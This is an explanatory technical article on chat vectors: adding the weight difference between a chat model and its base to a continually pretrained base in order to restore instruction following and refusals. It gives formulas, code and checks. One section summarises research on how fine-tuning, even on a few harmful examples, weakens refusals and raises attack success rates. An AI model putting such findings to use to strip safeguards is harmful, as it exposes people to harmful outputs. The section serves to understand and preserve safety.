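# Chat vectors: restoring instruction following and safety to continually pretrained language models by adding weight differences

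## Base models, chat models and the weight difference between them

A chat vector is the weights of a chat model, which can hold a conversation, minus the weights of its base model, which can only continue a text. Developers add this vector to a copy of the base model that has been trained further on new text, to make it conversational without another round of training.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), a group of researchers in Taiwan, introduced the name in *Chat Vector*. They wanted an assistant that would answer questions and decline harmful requests in Traditional Chinese. They started from Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta whose abilities are mostly in English, and trained the 13-billion-parameter version further on 3.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Chinese news, encyclopedia articles, government reports, dictionary entries and scientific writing. This kind of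 training improves a model's fluency in Chinese but doesn't turn it into an assistant. The usual next steps are to train on example answers in Chinese and then on human judgements about which of two answers is better. The group used GPT-4 to generate about 80,000 example answers, but they had no human preference data in Chinese. Meta had already collected such judgements for its own chat version of Llama 2 and published the weights from before and after that training, so the group used the chat vector to reuse Meta's work.

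### From raw text to an assistant

A language model is a very large formula that takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the formula that training adjusts. They are stored in tables of fixed shape, so the weights of two copies of a model still correspond one to one after different training, and a programmer can subtract one set from the other.

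Training begins from weights that hold no information. A program feeds in a stretch of text, checks how much probability the model gave to each token that really came next, and changes the weights slightly so that this probability rises. In symbols, it lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1}; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $x_i$ for the token at position $i$. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe running this process over 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. The product is a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may produce four more questions in the same vein, since on a web page either could follow.

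Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. For Llama 2, Meta first had annotators write 27,540 prompts with good answers, and trained the model on these with the same next-token loss, counted over the answers only. Annotators then wrote more prompts and chose the better of two answers from the model. Meta gathered more than a million such choices and trained two models on them to score answers, one for helpfulness and the other for safety. Each scorer was trained to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$, where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y_r$ is the one rejected, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Over several rounds, Meta then trained the chat model to give higher-scoring answers, partly by sampling many answers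 and training on the best, and later also by reinforcement learning.

All of these stages modify the same set of weights. There is no separate module for politeness or safety that a developer could move from one model to another, so the only convenient way to transfer the effects of post-training is to use the total change it made to the weights.

Post-training also fixes a conversation format. A chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, so software has to turn the conversation into one sequence and mark who is speaking. According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, it does this with a chat template, which puts special tokens around each message. Two chat models from the same base can have different templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both descend from Mistral 7B, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts each user message between opening and closing instruction markers, while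 Zephyr-7B labels every message with the speaker's role. Such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also add a marker at the very end to show that the assistant's turn has begun, and without it a model may continue the user's message. A chat vector comes from training on one particular set of markers, so the sensible default is to use those same markers when prompting the model it is added to.

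### Instruction following, refusal and values

Three kinds of behaviour matter when someone judges a repair, and a model can have one without the others.

Instruction following means carrying out the instructions in a prompt, including those about form. Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, measured it in part with IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. Tests like this don't check whether answers are harmful, so a model could pass every item and still explain how to build a bomb.

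A model refuses when it declines a request that it treats as harmful. In one training example that Touvron and colleagues print, the prompt asks for a brutal roast of the user, with swearing. The annotator declines, calls hurtful language unacceptable and suggests constructive feedback instead. Many people would have written the roast, so which requests a model refuses depends on who wrote the guidelines and the examples.

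"Values" is the loosest of the terms. Huang and colleagues write of "human value alignment" and give helpfulness and harmlessness as the criteria. Their experiments measure this by whether the output is toxic and whether it is safe in categories such as insult, discrimination, crime, privacy and mental health. The term covers more than refusal, since a model can answer a question in an abusive or bigoted way, but much less than people usually mean by values. These values originate with Meta's annotators, who applied Meta's rules. Meta excluded comparisons in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer answer. Its testing before release was in English. A team that transfers this training to a Traditional Chinese model also transfers those choices.

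### Continual pretraining

In continual pretraining, a developer takes an existing model and continues the first stage of training, lowering the next-token loss on text the developer chooses. If the existing model is a base model, the result is an adapted base.

The most common reason for continued pretraining is to improve a model's command of a language, as in the Taiwanese case. Most groups can't train a model from scratch, and a model already trained on 2 trillion tokens has learned grammar, facts and some reasoning that a few billion tokens of Chinese can build on. Another reason is to add recent information. Jindal and colleagues trained on up to a billion tokens from news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, dates they chose so that the text would be new to Llama 3.1. An organisation may also hold documents that no public model was trained on. Cao, Wu and colleagues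 (2025) imitated this case in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* by training Llama 3.1 on new material and then asking 60 questions about it. In each case, the developer has plenty of raw text but few or no worked examples of an assistant using it.

The adapted base model then needs post-training, and the direct way is to repeat it from the start. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, a 2026 paper, describes this approach for GaMS3, a Slovene model that went through continual pretraining, then training on many types of task in Slovene, then training for general chat. The team included 459 Slovene safety examples in the last stage and held none back for validation because the set was so small. The chat version of Llama 3 was based on 10 million human-annotated examples, according to its model card. Outsiders cannot rerun the original post-training on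 the new base because, as Jindal and colleagues point out, the companies behind Llama and Qwen have not released the data.

A developer could instead run continual pretraining on the chat model and skip adding the weight difference afterward, but training on raw text tends to weaken the instruction following and safety behavior learned in post-training.

### The formula

Write $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the weights of the original base model, $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ for those of its chat model and $\theta_{\text{adapted}}$ for those of the adapted base. The chat vector is

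$$\tau = \theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}},$$

and the pretraining shift, the change that continual pretraining made, is

$$\delta = \theta_{\text{adapted}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

The transplant adds the chat vector to the adapted base:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{adapted}} + \alpha\tau = \theta_{\text{base}} + \delta + \alpha\tau.$$

The number $\alpha$ is called the strength. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the adapted base unchanged, and setting $\alpha = 1$ adds the whole chat vector. The base model and chat model used to compute $\tau$ are called the donor pair.

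In an invented example, a single weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the chat model and 0.46 in the adapted base. Then $\tau$ is 0.03 and $\delta$ is −0.04, and adding $\tau$ at full strength gives a repaired weight of 0.49, or 0.475 at half strength. The same sum is repeated for every weight in the model, which requires no data or gradients.

Without continual pretraining, $\delta = 0$ and a transplant at $\alpha = 1$ returns the original chat model exactly, which is a useful check on the code. At $\alpha = 1$, adding the chat vector to the adapted base also gives the same weights as adding the pretraining shift to the chat model, even where papers describe these as separate procedures.

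Subtracting one model's weights from another's makes sense only if the entries correspond. Cao and colleagues call models "homologous" if they have the same number of layers, attention heads and dimensions, and the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Vocabulary expansion, which adds tokens for a new language, breaks the tokenizer condition. Even when the shapes match, two models that started from different random weights can be subtracted without an error, but there is no reason to expect the result to mean anything. The derivations in this literature assume that the models were trained from the same original model.

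### One idea, several names

The chat vector is a kind of task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues defined in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of the model it started from. They added task vectors to give a model a skill and subtracted them to remove one. They also combined them into analogies, which are the closest forerunner of the chat vector. In one example, there are labelled Amazon reviews for training a model to tell praise from complaint, but only unlabelled reviews from Yelp. The group took the task vector for Amazon sentiment, added the vector from plain next-token-style training on Yelp text and subtracted the corresponding vector for Amazon text. They used the result in place of the missing Yelp sentiment vector. The method of Huang and colleagues is roughly the same, with English in place of Amazon, Chinese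 in place of Yelp and conversation in place of sentiment. It needs no term for plain English text because the base model has already been trained on English.

Huang and colleagues posted their paper in October 2023 and credited task vectors as the inspiration. They proposed replacing the usual sequence of continual pretraining, training on example answers and preference training with continual pretraining and a single addition of the weight difference. The same formula later appeared under other names. In May 2024, Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) arrived at it in *RE-Adapt* from work on adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train and then add to a frozen model. They observed that the difference between a chat model and its base is in effect an adapter that somebody else has already trained. Their version puts a multiplier on both changes, so developers can reduce the strength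 of the new knowledge as well as the chat behaviour.

In October 2024, Jindal and colleagues at Samsung followed with the "instruction residual", which uses the same equation as the Taiwanese paper. They do not cite that paper, and they wrote that to their knowledge they were the first to discover that instruction-following ability can be transferred between models with a common ancestor. Cao and colleagues at Meta called their version ParamΔ and intended it for wider use. Companies release new base models every few months, and each release makes the existing chat models out of date. Adding the old weight difference to the new base saves a round of post-training. Cao and colleagues recommend the method for four situations, one of which is continual pretraining.

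Symbols vary between the papers, and one conflict can mislead readers. Fleshman and Van Durme use $\alpha$ for the multiplier on the new knowledge and $\beta$ for the multiplier on the chat behaviour.

| Work | Name of the difference | Base, chat and adapted weights | Multiplier on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | chat vector, $\tau$ | $\theta_{PLM}$, $\theta_{chat}$, $\theta_{CP}$ | none in the formula; 0.5 in some tests |
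| Fleshman and Van Durme | RE-Adapter, $\Delta$ | $\Phi$, $\Theta$, $\Phi + \Psi$ | $\beta$ |
| Jindal and colleagues | instruction residual, $\Theta_r$ | $\theta_b^{d1}$, $\theta_i^{d1v1}$, $\theta_b^{d1d2}$ | none |
| Cao and colleagues | parameter delta, $\Delta\Theta$ | $\Theta_{base}$, $\Theta_{post}$, $\Theta_{cpt}$ | $\alpha$ |

By 2026, adding a chat vector had become a standard step. *ELO* (2026), a recipe for more efficient continual pretraining in several languages, adds the chat vector and then trains on 31,000 example conversations, half in the target language and half in English. The chat vector gives the model a head start on post-training but does not replace it. In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) group the chat vector, RE-Adapt and ParamΔ in one line of work. They train a small adapter on the base model, using the chat model's probabilities to weight each token, and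 then add the adapter to the chat model rather than adding a chat vector to the base model.

### What the difference contains

*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) describes the chat vector as "considered to capture the capabilities acquired during post-training", which is the common understanding. By definition, the vector contains the change in every weight. Those changes include the ones that make the model answer a question instead of extending it, respond to the template's markers and distinguish a roast from an insult. They may also include a leaning towards English, the language in which Meta tested the model. The subtraction does not separate these changes, so a developer who adds the vector adds all of them. The developer also adds them to weights that have since changed by $\delta$, and Meta did no training on those changed weights.

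A chat vector may not transfer every behaviour equally reliably. A model that answers fluently and follows instructions in Chinese may still fail to refuse a dangerous request in Chinese. The clearest test would compare the repaired model with one given the original preference training on the adapted base. Huang and colleagues could not run this test because they had no access to Meta's data, and they left open whether a chat vector can fully replace that training.

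## What continual pretraining takes away from a chat model

A developer who wants an open model to learn a new language or field must first choose whether to train the base model or the chat model. The chat model already answers questions, and if that behaviour survived continual pretraining, the developer would need neither new post-training nor a chat vector.

Jindal and colleagues trained both the base model and the chat model on the same news articles. They advise against using the chat model for this, because it lost much of its instruction following. Huang and colleagues came to a similar view with Llama 2. After continual pretraining and then training on example answers, the chat model did worse than a base model that went through the same two stages and then received the chat vector.

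### Why raw text erodes chat behaviour

Continual pretraining raises the probability of each next token in the training text. In a news article, a question from the journalist is usually followed by another sentence from the journalist. The article has no examples of responding to a user's request, stopping when the response is complete, or refusing. If the model gets worse at any of these, the loss doesn't rise, so nothing in the training corrects it. The weights that produce chat behaviour keep changing because the model also uses them to predict news.

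The markers of the chat template are missing too. Raw text has no user or assistant turns, so developers usually leave the template out during this stage. The effect on the marker that ends a turn follows from the loss. Let $z_v$ be the score that the model gives to token $v$ before it converts all the scores into probabilities. If the token that really came next is $x_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\bigl(-\log P(x_i)\bigr) = P(v) \qquad \text{for every } v \neq x_i.$$

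$P(v)$ is always positive, so each training step lowers the score of every token that did not come next. The end-of-turn marker never comes next in raw text, unless the developer also uses it to separate documents. Each reduction is tiny, since the model already assigns the marker a low probability in the middle of an article, but training makes hundreds of millions of these reductions.

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) found signs of this damage in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*. They trained chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on raw text in seven languages, without the template. They then repaired the models, partly by copying back the original weights for the template's markers. Without this step, the repaired Llama 3.1 scored 8 points lower on IFEval and 21 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They had also added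 10,000 tokens to the vocabulary, which alters the same tables of weights, so plain continual pretraining may do less harm to the markers.

*IKnow* (2025) turns raw text into exercises and places them inside an instruction-and-response template, so the model keeps training on that format while it learns the content. Question-answering accuracy improved in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

A developer who watches only the loss may not notice the damage. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, adapted models to new languages with and without some English in the training text. Both versions predicted held-out text in the new language equally well, but the one trained without English soon lost much of its in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and later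 did worse on tasks in the new language. In-context learning is an ability of base models, so this result isn't direct evidence about refusal or conversation, but it does show that a developer needs to test behaviour during training as well as the loss.

### A chat model after a billion tokens of Chinese

Li and Lee (2024) made one of the early measurements in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from websites and news pages. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is only about 250 weight updates.

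When asked in Chinese about Mexico City, the original chat model replied in English with a numbered list. After continual pretraining, the model replied in Chinese but kept repeating a sentence about the city's long history and rich cultural resources. Asked about climate change and ecosystems, it said only that there were several main effects. It could still write an orderly comparison of two programming languages in English.

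To measure repetition, Li and Lee prompted the models with 2,000 sentences from TED talks and counted runs of four tokens:

$$\text{rep-4} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different four-token runs}}{\text{number of four-token runs}}.$$

This score rose from 0.103 to 0.552 with Chinese prompts and from 0.080 to 0.137 with English prompts. The training text is unlikely to be the cause, since it scored 0.141. The original Llama 2 base model scored 0.796 on the Chinese prompts, so continual pretraining moved the chat model's score well over half the way back to the base model's.

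The toxicity test used ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, and a classifier that flagged toxic continuations. The share of toxic outputs rose from 0.22% to 5.74% with Chinese prompts and stayed near zero with English ones. Knowledge hardly changed. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, rose from 46.6 to 49.1, and the score on a Chinese equivalent rose from 32.9 to 33.4. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) likewise found low to moderate forgetting after continual pretraining on specialist fields, and suggests that current methods avoid much of the severe forgetting reported in older work. But a model that keeps its knowledge can still behave worse.

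Before continual pretraining, the chat model answered 99% of the Chinese prompts in English, so its low repetition and toxicity scores are mostly for English text. Afterwards, it answered 83.5% of them in Chinese. Some of the decline is forgetting, but some may be because the model never chatted well in Chinese, which didn't show while it was answering in English.

Li and Lee then looked for a simple way to prevent the decline. They tried freezing the first or last ten layers, the attention modules, which combine information from different tokens, or the feed-forward modules, which process each token separately. They also tried two kinds of adapter, a low-rank one (LoRA) with 0.06% as many weights as the model and the still smaller (IA)³, which only rescales some of the model's internal signals. All the figures below come from Chinese prompts.

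| What the training could change | Answers in Chinese (%) | Repetition (rep-4) | Toxic outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chat model) | 0.95 | 0.103 | 0.22 |
| All weights | 83.50 | 0.552 | 5.74 |
| All but the first ten layers | 89.20 | 0.599 | 7.12 |
| All but the last ten layers | 76.25 | 0.524 | 4.69 |
| All but the attention modules | 58.50 | 0.401 | 3.15 |
| All but the feed-forward modules | 63.80 | 0.443 | 3.31 |
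| Low-rank adapter, low learning rate | 28.85 | 0.244 | 0.79 |
| Low-rank adapter, ten times that rate | 90.85 | 0.621 | 7.97 |
| (IA)³ adapter, low learning rate | 1.10 | 0.109 | 0.17 |

The models that answered more often in Chinese also repeated themselves more. Training with a low-rank adapter seems to protect the model at the low learning rate, but the model still answers mostly in English. At the higher rate, it answers in Chinese and has the worst scores in the table.

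A rough calculation suggests that freezing and small adapters mainly changed how often the model wrote Chinese and did not make its Chinese answers much less repetitive. If the English answers kept the original repetition score of about 0.10, the Chinese answers must have averaged between 0.59 and 0.67 in every run that produced a substantial number of them.

Safety scores in a new language can also go up. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' 2024 experiments, chat models scored better on translated versions of ToxiGen and a second hate-speech test after continual pretraining. But scores on these tests depend on whether the model assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones. A model that can barely read Amharic will do badly at this and will improve as it learns the language, even if it refuses no more requests than before. On TruthfulQA, however, which asks questions that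 invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1's score fell by 14 points after the same training.

### How the loss grows with the amount of text

A change of language complicates all of these comparisons. Jindal and colleagues avoided this problem by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens of news to update its knowledge.

The main test of instruction following was IFEval, where one prompt may contain several instructions. The most lenient score is the percentage of individual instructions the model follows, under a loose check that allows things like an extra introductory line. The strictest is the percentage of prompts in which the model follows every instruction exactly.

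| Tokens of news | IFEval, instructions, loose | IFEval, whole prompts, strict | GSM8K, answer in any form | GSM8K, answer in the required form | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 35.3 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 63.8 |
| 100 million | 45.7 | 29.2 | 69.2 | 65.4 | 66.0 |
| 500 million | 45.3 | 26.8 | 68.1 | 59.7 | 65.4 |
| 1 billion | 41.0 | 22.6 | 68.0 | 55.4 | 65.5 |

More than half of the drop in the lenient IFEval score came in the first 100 million tokens (about 150,000 articles), so even a short run of continual pretraining can weaken a chat model's ability to follow instructions.

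One of the two GSM8K columns counts a correct number anywhere in the output, while the other counts it only if the answer follows the layout of the worked examples in the prompt. The two scores were almost equal at the start but more than 12 points apart after a billion tokens. The model could still solve most of the problems it had solved before, but it had become much less reliable at presenting the answer as the examples did.

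The base model's lenient IFEval score barely changed over the same training, rising from 19.1 to 20.1. This is limited evidence that the base model is robust, because it followed few instructions to begin with and its score had little room to fall. The practical reason to start from the base model is that the developer can add instruction following afterwards from a source the training hasn't damaged. Jindal and colleagues did not measure refusal.

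Newer models show losses of a similar size. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 Instruct, an open chat model with public training data, on 200 million tokens of raw text in each of five languages that are rare on the web: Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. When they then tested the 7-billion-parameter model in English, its IFEval score fell from 67.5 to 45.6, and its win rate against GPT-4 in a test of open-ended answers fell by 68%, to 10.4%. Across four tests of chat and instruction following, the average relative loss was 34.1% for this model and 32.3% for the 13-billion-parameter model. They report that their findings also hold for the later OLMo 3.

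Li and Lee found little repetition or toxicity in English output, although the TruthfulQA score fell from 44.6 to 40.2. They did not test instruction following. The OLMo results show that training on another language can also make a model much worse at assisting its existing English-speaking users.

Freezing looked more promising in the OLMo experiments. Updating a random half of the weight matrices cut the average loss in the 7-billion-parameter model to 18.0%, and a low-rank method cut it to 9.0%, though the model then learned less of the new language. The group's own method cut the loss to 5.9% by running 500 of the original post-training examples through the model to find the weights that mattered most for them, then freezing those weights. This suggests Li and Lee's choice of whole layers or modules was too crude, but the better choice requires examples like those from the original post-training.

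### When the chat model is a reasonable start

Some teams do start from the chat model, usually because they plan to repeat post-training. *Intern-S1* (2025), which describes a model for scientific work, compared starting from the chat model with starting from the base model at a small scale. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, starting from the chat model gave similar results, or better ones where the original post-training had added a lot of ability.

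*Jais 3* (2026) follows this route on a much larger scale. Its developers adapted K2 Horizon, a family of open models of up to 375 billion parameters, to Arabic. They trained the post-trained models on about 200 billion more tokens, about 200 times as many as in Li and Lee's experiment. A quarter of these tokens were replay, meaning text from the model's earlier training, which included worked reasoning and records of the model using tools. Arabic conversations made up another 2.7%. A short final stage used much more text in chat format. The developers then post-trained the models again on about 41 billion tokens of examples, some of them about safety, and then used reinforcement learning.

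This is a sensible recipe for a well-funded team, but it doesn't show how much chat behaviour the continual pretraining removed, because the later stages would have restored it. Other researchers could measure the loss, since the team released the weights from every stage. The recipe also requires the original model's training data for the replay. K2 Horizon's developers published theirs, or instructions for recreating it, but a team that starts from Llama or Qwen would have to find a substitute.

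### Why refusals are easy to lose

Most research on why refusals disappear examines fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a chat model on a fairly small set of tasks or example answers. The studies below are also all about fine-tuning, and none tests continual pretraining on raw text.

The losses can be large even when the new material is harmless. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports that training low-rank adapters on one specialist field after another lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score by 47.8 points, from about 91. When safety examples were mixed into the training, the score still fell to 64.8.

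Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat this as ordinary forgetting, with safety training as the first task a model learned and the customer's data as the second. They fine-tuned three small models on mathematics, sentiment and code, and tried several standard methods for protecting an earlier task. With these methods, the models consistently gave harmful answers to a smaller share of harmful prompts than with plain fine-tuning. The best method kept a store of harmful prompts and trained the model to reproduce its original token scores on them. So standard methods against forgetting help preserve refusals, but this doesn't explain why refusals are so fragile.

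One possible reason is that post-training uses far less data than pretraining. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) build on the idea that language models are elastic, meaning that further training after a little post-training tends to move them back towards what they learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned two chat models on sets of 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by how strongly each one would change the weights. For Qwen2.5 7B, the examples with the strongest effect raised the success rate of harmful prompts from 2.1% to 18.4%, while those with a moderate effect raised it to only 5.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 3.2% to 15.1% with the strongest examples and to 4.9% with the moderate ones. The strongest examples also left both models' predictions closer to those of their base models.

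Many of these damaging examples were short-answer tasks, where the chat model would have written at length. This mismatch of format was enough to weaken refusals. It is reasonable to expect something similar from raw text, which does not fit the chat format at all and trains the model directly towards the kind of text it saw in pretraining. But the evidence for the mechanism is still modest. When Bach and colleagues checked whether the strong examples pushed the weights back towards the base model, they found weak to moderate correlations, and only in the last layer.

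*RefusalGuard* (2026) examines the patterns of activity inside a model that accompany refusal. After a model was fine-tuned on as few as ten harmful examples, harmful prompts activated these patterns less strongly, and attacks succeeded more often. These results concern deliberate misuse. Continual pretraining on ordinary raw text, which contains few such examples, may weaken the patterns differently.

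The most specific proposal concerns the wording of refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models 1,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones. The most common five-word opening began about 1% of the answers to harmless prompts. Llama 3 8B Instruct began half of its answers to harmful prompts with "I cannot provide information". Zhang and colleagues argue that the model has learned to answer many different requests with one stock phrase that has little connection to the content of each request. They call this an outlier, and suggest that later updates easily remove it because little of the model's other language supports it.

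They tested this by training models to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a reply written for that prompt. The models learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast, reproducing them almost perfectly after about 100 steps, even on harmful prompts they had not seen. Both also required similarly large changes to the weights, with gradient sizes of 58.6 and 54.4, compared with 7.3 for the tailored replies. As Zhang and colleagues note, this comparison can't separate the effect of a reply's length from the effect of its connection to the prompt.

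To test whether tailored replies last longer, the group trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts, and then on another 10,000 harmless ones. They measured the percentage of harmful answers before and after the second stage.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Tailored replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 35.1 → 60.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |

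Every model ended up safer with tailored replies than with fixed ones, which makes tailored replies a possible remedy. But they clearly slowed the decline in safety only in Llama. In Mistral, safety fell by nearly the same amount with either kind of reply, and in Qwen it fell slightly more with tailored replies, though from a better start. Stock phrasing is probably one cause of fragile refusals, but it leaves much of the decline unexplained.

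Unlike continual pretraining, the second stage also directly taught the model to comply, by training it to answer thousands of requests. Raw text never shows the model what to write when a user makes a request, so if continual pretraining removes refusals, it does so less directly.

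## Choosing the models and adding the difference

A developer who avoids these losses by training the base model still has to turn it into an assistant. Adding the weight difference is simple arithmetic, but choosing compatible models and checking the result is harder.

### The procedure

1. Confirm that the chat model and the adapted base both descend from the base model, and that every tensor (a named table of weights) has the same shape in all three. If the continual pretraining used an adapter, merge it into the weights first. Avoid copies compressed to 4 bits, which are too coarse to hold small differences.
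2. Load the three checkpoints, the files that hold the saved weights.
3. Subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's.
4. Multiply the difference by the strength, which is 1 for a plain transplant.
5. Add the product to the adapted base and save the sum.
6. Copy the chat template and the list of stop tokens from the donor's chat model.
7. Run a smoke test, a handful of quick checks for gross errors.

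In PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, the arithmetic takes three lines:

```python
for name in adapted:
    tau = chat[name].float() - base[name].float()
    repaired[name] = (adapted[name].float() + alpha * tau).to(torch.bfloat16)
```

Ready-made tools can also add the difference. Song and Utiyama (2026), in *OPTIMER*, used mergekit on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that they had trained further on Japanese, Chinese, mathematics and code. They left out the embedding and output layers, the tables that turn tokens into the model's internal numbers and back. This is necessary after vocabulary expansion because the tables no longer match. If they do match, leaving them out discards whatever the model learned about the template's markers in post-training.

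Most open models use two bytes per weight, so an 8-billion-parameter checkpoint takes 16 GB. Holding the three input checkpoints and the result in memory takes 64 GB, or 560 GB for 70-billion-parameter models. A program needs far less memory if it reads one tensor at a time from each file. The largest tensor in Llama 3 8B has about 525 million weights, so four copies at four bytes per weight fit in 9 GB. The calculation doesn't need a graphics processor. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) compared pairs of checkpoints of up to 8 billion parameters on an ordinary processor in 22 to 56 seconds.

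If the stop tokens aren't updated, adding the chat vector can appear to have failed even when it worked. A continually pretrained model normally comes with the base model's settings, which stop generation only at the end of a document. After the chat vector is added, the model finishes its answer and produces the chat model's end-of-turn token, but the software ignores it, and the model goes on to write the user's next message.

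The smoke test can start by adding the chat vector to the unadapted base, which should reproduce the chat model. The next check is the size of the chat vector relative to the base weights. Wang divided the L2 norm of the chat vector by that of the base weights and got 0.6% for Mistral 7B v0.3, 1.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, 4.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15.6% for Llama 3.2 1B. An older model, Gemma 1 2B, reached 61%. Two unrelated sets of weights with equal norms would give about 141%, so a figure near that suggests the wrong base model.

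Post-training also changes nearly every tensor. All 291 tensors differed between the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, as did all but 2 of 339 in Qwen2.5 7B. If many tensors are identical in the two models, the program has probably loaded the same checkpoint twice.

The last check is to run a dozen prompts in the donor's chat template: questions in English and in the target language, an instruction about format, a second turn that depends on the first, and a few requests the model should refuse. These show whether the model answers and then stops generating, but they are too few to show how safe it is.

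### Checking that the models are related

Two models can have weights of the same shapes without one being derived from the other or both from a common base. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B, which have the same architecture, although Meta trained each from its own random starting weights. Related models can also have weights of different shapes, which makes subtraction impossible, as with Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta made by pruning Llama 3.1 8B.

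Shared starting weights matter because the order of units inside a model is arbitrary. A feed-forward module contains thousands of units, and shuffling them, together with the weights that lead into and out of each, doesn't change what the module computes. Wang shuffled the units in one block of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The output stayed the same apart from rounding error, but the cosine similarity between the block's feed-forward weights and the chat model's fell from about 1 to 0.002. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated.) If two models are trained from different starting weights, nothing makes the same function end up in the same position in both, so subtracting them entry by entry compares weights that do different jobs.

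Zhu and colleagues turned this into a test. For each layer, they pair the feed-forward units of the two models one-to-one so that the paired units' input weights are as similar as possible. If the models are related, this mostly matches each unit with the one in the same position, whereas the order is random if they are unrelated. They then use a rank correlation to compute a p-value, the probability of seeing this much order by chance.

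The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. The p-value was 0.60 for Llama and Llama 2, which are unrelated, and too small for the computer to represent for Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model trained on another 750 billion tokens. Few teams will continue pretraining for longer than that, so the test should work on almost any adapted base. Comparing the models' predictions is much less reliable. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but its predictions were further from Llama 2's than the first Llama's were.

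Cosine similarity is a quicker check. Wang found values above 0.99 between base models and their chat versions. Four models with heavy continual pretraining on code or mathematics scored between 0.53 and 0.75 against their Qwen2.5 base models. An adapted base can therefore differ greatly from its parent and still be recognisable, but a value near zero points to the wrong parent or a reordered copy.

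Resemblance within a product line is weaker evidence of a common base. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer in more than 110 pairs of models. Models of different sizes from the same series resembled each other more than models from different developers did, but less than models with a common base. Resemblance within a series can come from a shared training recipe, so it doesn't establish that the models share the weights needed to transplant a chat vector.

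### One weight in bfloat16

Suppose a weight is 0.120 in the base model, 0.135 in the chat model and 0.180 in the adapted base. The chat vector's entry for that weight is 0.135 − 0.120 = 0.015. Adding it to the adapted base gives 0.195 at full strength and 0.1875 at half strength.

The computer's answer differs slightly from the exact one because of rounding. Open models usually come in bfloat16, a two-byte number format with 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Between 0.125 and 0.25, these values are about 0.00098 apart.

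| | Base | Chat | Adapted | Repaired, full strength | Repaired, half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 0.12000 | 0.13500 | 0.18000 | 0.19500 | 0.18750 |
| Stored in bfloat16 | 0.12012 | 0.13477 | 0.17969 | 0.19434 | 0.18750 |

The full-strength result differs from 0.19531, the bfloat16 value closest to 0.195. All three starting numbers lost some precision when their developers saved them, and no later arithmetic can recover it.

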